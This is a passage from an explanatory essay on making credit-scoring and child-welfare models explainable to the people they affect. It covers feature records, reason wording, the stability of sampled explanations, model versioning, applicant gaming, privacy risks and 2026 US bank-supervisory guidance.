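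Most of the problems had little to do with faithfulness. SHAP is straightforward for a linear model, but the first version listed every factor, including hundreds that hardly mattered, so the team cut the list to ten. The sandbox let people change a child's age without changing the separate columns for age bands, so it could describe a child who can't exist. When screeners thought the score was wrong, they disregarded the model for that case instead of using the explanation to find the error.

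### Commercial tools for credit models

Lenders can also buy explanation software. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluates tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) alongside free ones. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, worked on the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. The study judges the tools by how well they help with tasks that lending rules require, such as keeping a model from discriminating.

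For that job, searching for alternative models worked better than relying on explanations. A short paper drawn from the same study reports that automated tools that look for less discriminatory models can improve measures of fairness, in contrast to less automated approaches. If a lender manually drops the feature that contributes most to a gap between groups, correlated features can take over its role, so the gap may remain while accuracy falls. The automated tools in effect search the Rashomon set with fairness as a criterion. The lender ends up with a different model and has to produce new explanations for it.

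### Records and wording

Once the lender has chosen its model and method, it must also be able to trace each feature to its source before it sends our applicant a letter. Her recorded debt ratio of 42% is based on debt payments of $1,680 a month. Suppose $200 of that is for the loan she co-signed for her brother, and the lender's definition excludes co-signed loans. The correct ratio is then 37%. She can discover the error only if the lender kept the list of loans it used to calculate the ratio on the day of the decision, because her file at the credit bureau will have changed by the time she complains.

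This step is no easier with an interpretable model than with an opaque model that uses the same four features. The interpretable model helps only because its developers had a reason to keep the number of features small. A score based on embeddings of bank statements is worse than either, because its inputs have no source record that she could dispute.

Next, someone has to write an approved sentence for each reason and put it in a fixed table, so that two applicants with the same problem get the same words. Sibyl's developers learned to avoid the phrase "positive contribution", because a positive contribution to risk is bad for the child.

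The table also has to specify which columns belong together, and this can change the main reason. Say an opaque model gives a borrower −0.6 for a missed payment, −0.4 for card balances, −0.3 for a car loan and −0.2 for student loans. The missed payment is the main reason if the columns are listed separately, but grouping the other three as "debt" gives −0.9 and makes debt the main reason. The lender should settle the grouping before it sees any results, or staff could choose whichever one gives the more convenient reason. A four-feature scorecard needs no grouping. An EBM with pairs of features still needs a sentence for each pair, and it is hard to avoid awkward wording such as "your debt in combination with your missed payment".

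Percentages like the 55% for age are best left out. Staff calculate them by ignoring the signs of the contributions and dividing each one by the total. On the scorecard, our applicant's missed payment would account for 1.2/2.5, or 48%, of the decision. She might conclude that it was nearly decisive, although she would have been refused without it. If contributions were measured from zero on every feature, the same missed payment would account for only 25%.

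The reference point therefore has to stay fixed too. Some lenders might measure contributions relative to the average applicant and update that average every month. If the average debt ratio rose from 30% to 36% during a recession, our applicant's debt would contribute −0.3 instead of −0.6, although neither she nor the model had changed. An interpretable model needs a fixed reference point just as much, but anyone can convert its contributions from one reference point to another by subtraction, whereas an opaque model requires running SHAP again.

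### The same answer, in time to use it

If the applicant asks for her explanation twice, she should get the same one, but methods that rely on random samples may give her different ones. Suppose her debt actually contributes 17 percentage points and her credit applications 15, and the program estimates each with a typical random error of 2 points. The difference between the estimates then has a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the program will put them in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. With 16 times as many samples, the errors shrink to a quarter of their size and the order is wrong in about 0.2% of runs.

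Developers often make such programs repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which samples the program draws. The applicant then always gets the same list, but it still has a 24% chance of being in the wrong order, and nobody will notice because it never changes. Before fixing the seed, the lender should run the program with many different seeds and increase the number of samples until the order stops changing from seed to seed. A scorecard or an EBM avoids this problem because it looks up its contributions instead of estimating them.

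How quickly an explanation must be produced depends on who is waiting for it. An American lender has 30 days to notify an applicant, so a ten-minute calculation is fast enough for a letter. The child-welfare teams spend only five to ten minutes on a whole case, and a loan officer testing corrected figures with an applicant on the phone needs results within seconds. Bhatt and colleagues found that speed was a particular problem for explanations that search for influential past cases. Additive models are fast enough for all of these uses.

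### When the model changes

Suppose the lender refuses our applicant in December, retrains its model in January and receives her complaint in March. The January model can't explain the December refusal, so the lender needs the old model, the code that calculated its features, the reference point, the table of wording and the version of the explanation software, all stored under one label that also appears on her file.

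For a scorecard this is a page of numbers, and for an EBM it is a set of tables. A tabular foundation model needs much more, because it predicts directly from the old loans. The rows are in effect part of the model, so the lender must keep every row it supplied in December, perhaps a million, along with the exact version of the network. If a past borrower has his data deleted, the lender may no longer be able to reproduce our applicant's prediction. An EBM's tables would still give the same score.

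Retraining can also change a model's reasons without affecting its accuracy, as one would expect from the Rashomon effect. A lender can check for this by keeping 1,000 old applications and running every new model on them. It might find that the new model changes 30 decisions but gives a different main reason in 220 cases. Ordinary monitoring compares predictions with outcomes, so it would miss most of these changes. The data scientists whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted a similar way to check whether the drifting features were also the ones that most influenced the model's predictions.

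Interpretable models need this check as much as opaque ones do, since equally accurate GAMs can have very different curves. But with a GAM, a reviewer can plot January's debt curve over December's and see what changed. An opaque model has no such curves to compare, so the reviewer can see only that the reasons given for its predictions changed.

### Gaming and private data

People will act on what they read in the letter. If the applicant learns that every recent credit application lowers her score by 0.1, she may stop applying for six months. Whether that counts as gaming depends on why applications predict default. If they are a sign that someone is desperate for cash, she could stop applying and remain just as likely to default. Paying off debt, however, probably makes her less likely to default as well as raising her score.

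An interpretable model is easier to game because its whole formula may be public, which lets applicants work out the easiest way to pass. The lender can prefer features that people can improve only by becoming more likely to repay, and verify the ones that are easy to fake. It should do both even with an opaque model, because applicants can also learn what to change from that model's explanations, though more slowly.

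Explanations can also reveal other people's data. Bhatt and colleagues mention that many counterfactual programs return the closest case in the training set with a different outcome. If a lender used such a program and wrote to an applicant, "we would have approved you with an income of $51,300 and a debt ratio of 23%," those figures might describe an actual customer. Explanations that cite similar past borrowers carry the same risk. Sending the applicant an altered version of her own file is safer, provided the program didn't copy the changes from someone else's.

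A public EBM isn't completely safe either. If only one past borrower had a debt ratio above 95%, the height of the curve above that point depends heavily on whether that person repaid. Setting a minimum number of borrowers for each step reduces this risk and makes the curve more reliable.

### Someone who can correct an error

Suppose the applicant writes back to say that the co-signed loan isn't hers. Someone at the lender has to read the letter, decide whether the definition of debt includes such loans, correct the figure and run the model again. An employee can recalculate the scorecard's result by hand, but needs access to the stored version of an opaque model to rerun it. The rest of the work is the same for both.

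Authority matters more than software at this point. The screeners in Colorado could override the model when they thought it was wrong, because the decision was theirs. A customer-service employee who sees the mistake can't help the applicant without the authority to change the record or reverse the refusal. The employee also needs a way to report the cause. If the credit bureau's data mixes up co-signed loans with people's own, other applicants have the wrong ratio too, and most of them will never complain.

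### What American bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors could require all this, but in 2026 they mostly describe it as good practice. The main federal document is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued together in April 2026. It describes an inventory of models, adequate documentation, testing before use, monitoring afterwards and review by experts who are independent enough to object. A bank that buys a model should understand its design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

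The guidance says very little about explainability. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, saying they may be more practical than examining the theory behind a model. It thus treats explanations as a way for the bank's own validators to check the model, much as the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews did. It doesn't tell banks how to confirm that the reasons in a refusal letter are the ones the model used.

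The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank for ignoring it, although they still can for breaking the law or managing models unsafely. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew the 2011 guidance, which had given financial firms a reason to want explanations for their internal audits. It also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The duty to give applicants accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and is unaffected.

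In November the OCC, which oversees national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the government's new term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions, and its 16 components include compliance, testing, and documentation and auditability. It suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. But according to a footnote, the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agents, so the new framework matters more for a lender that uses a language model than for one that uses an EBM.

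According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. It may still influence them, since *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks usually follow such guidance closely even when it isn't binding.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of a model refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal that involves AI, and independent audits of lending models. The demand for audits seems more important, because American applicants already have a right to reasons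 but can't tell from a refusal letter whether the reasons are true.

State regulators may get closer to such checks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that they supervise about 79% of American banks and that in September 2026 their umbrella organisation published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. The guide includes generative AI, which the April guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By November, PYMNTS reported, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision for banks and other financial companies. The wider coverage matters because many personal loans come from lenders that aren't banks.

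An examiner with access to a lender's stored model versions could test its letters. She could pick 50 refusals at random, have the lender rerun the model that made each decision, and compare the results with the reasons it sent. For a scorecard, she could do the sums herself. For an opaque model, she would also have to change the features named in each letter and check whether the prediction changed as the letter implied. If all 50 letters passed, up to about 6% of the lender's other letters could still be wrong, so a large lender would need a bigger sample.
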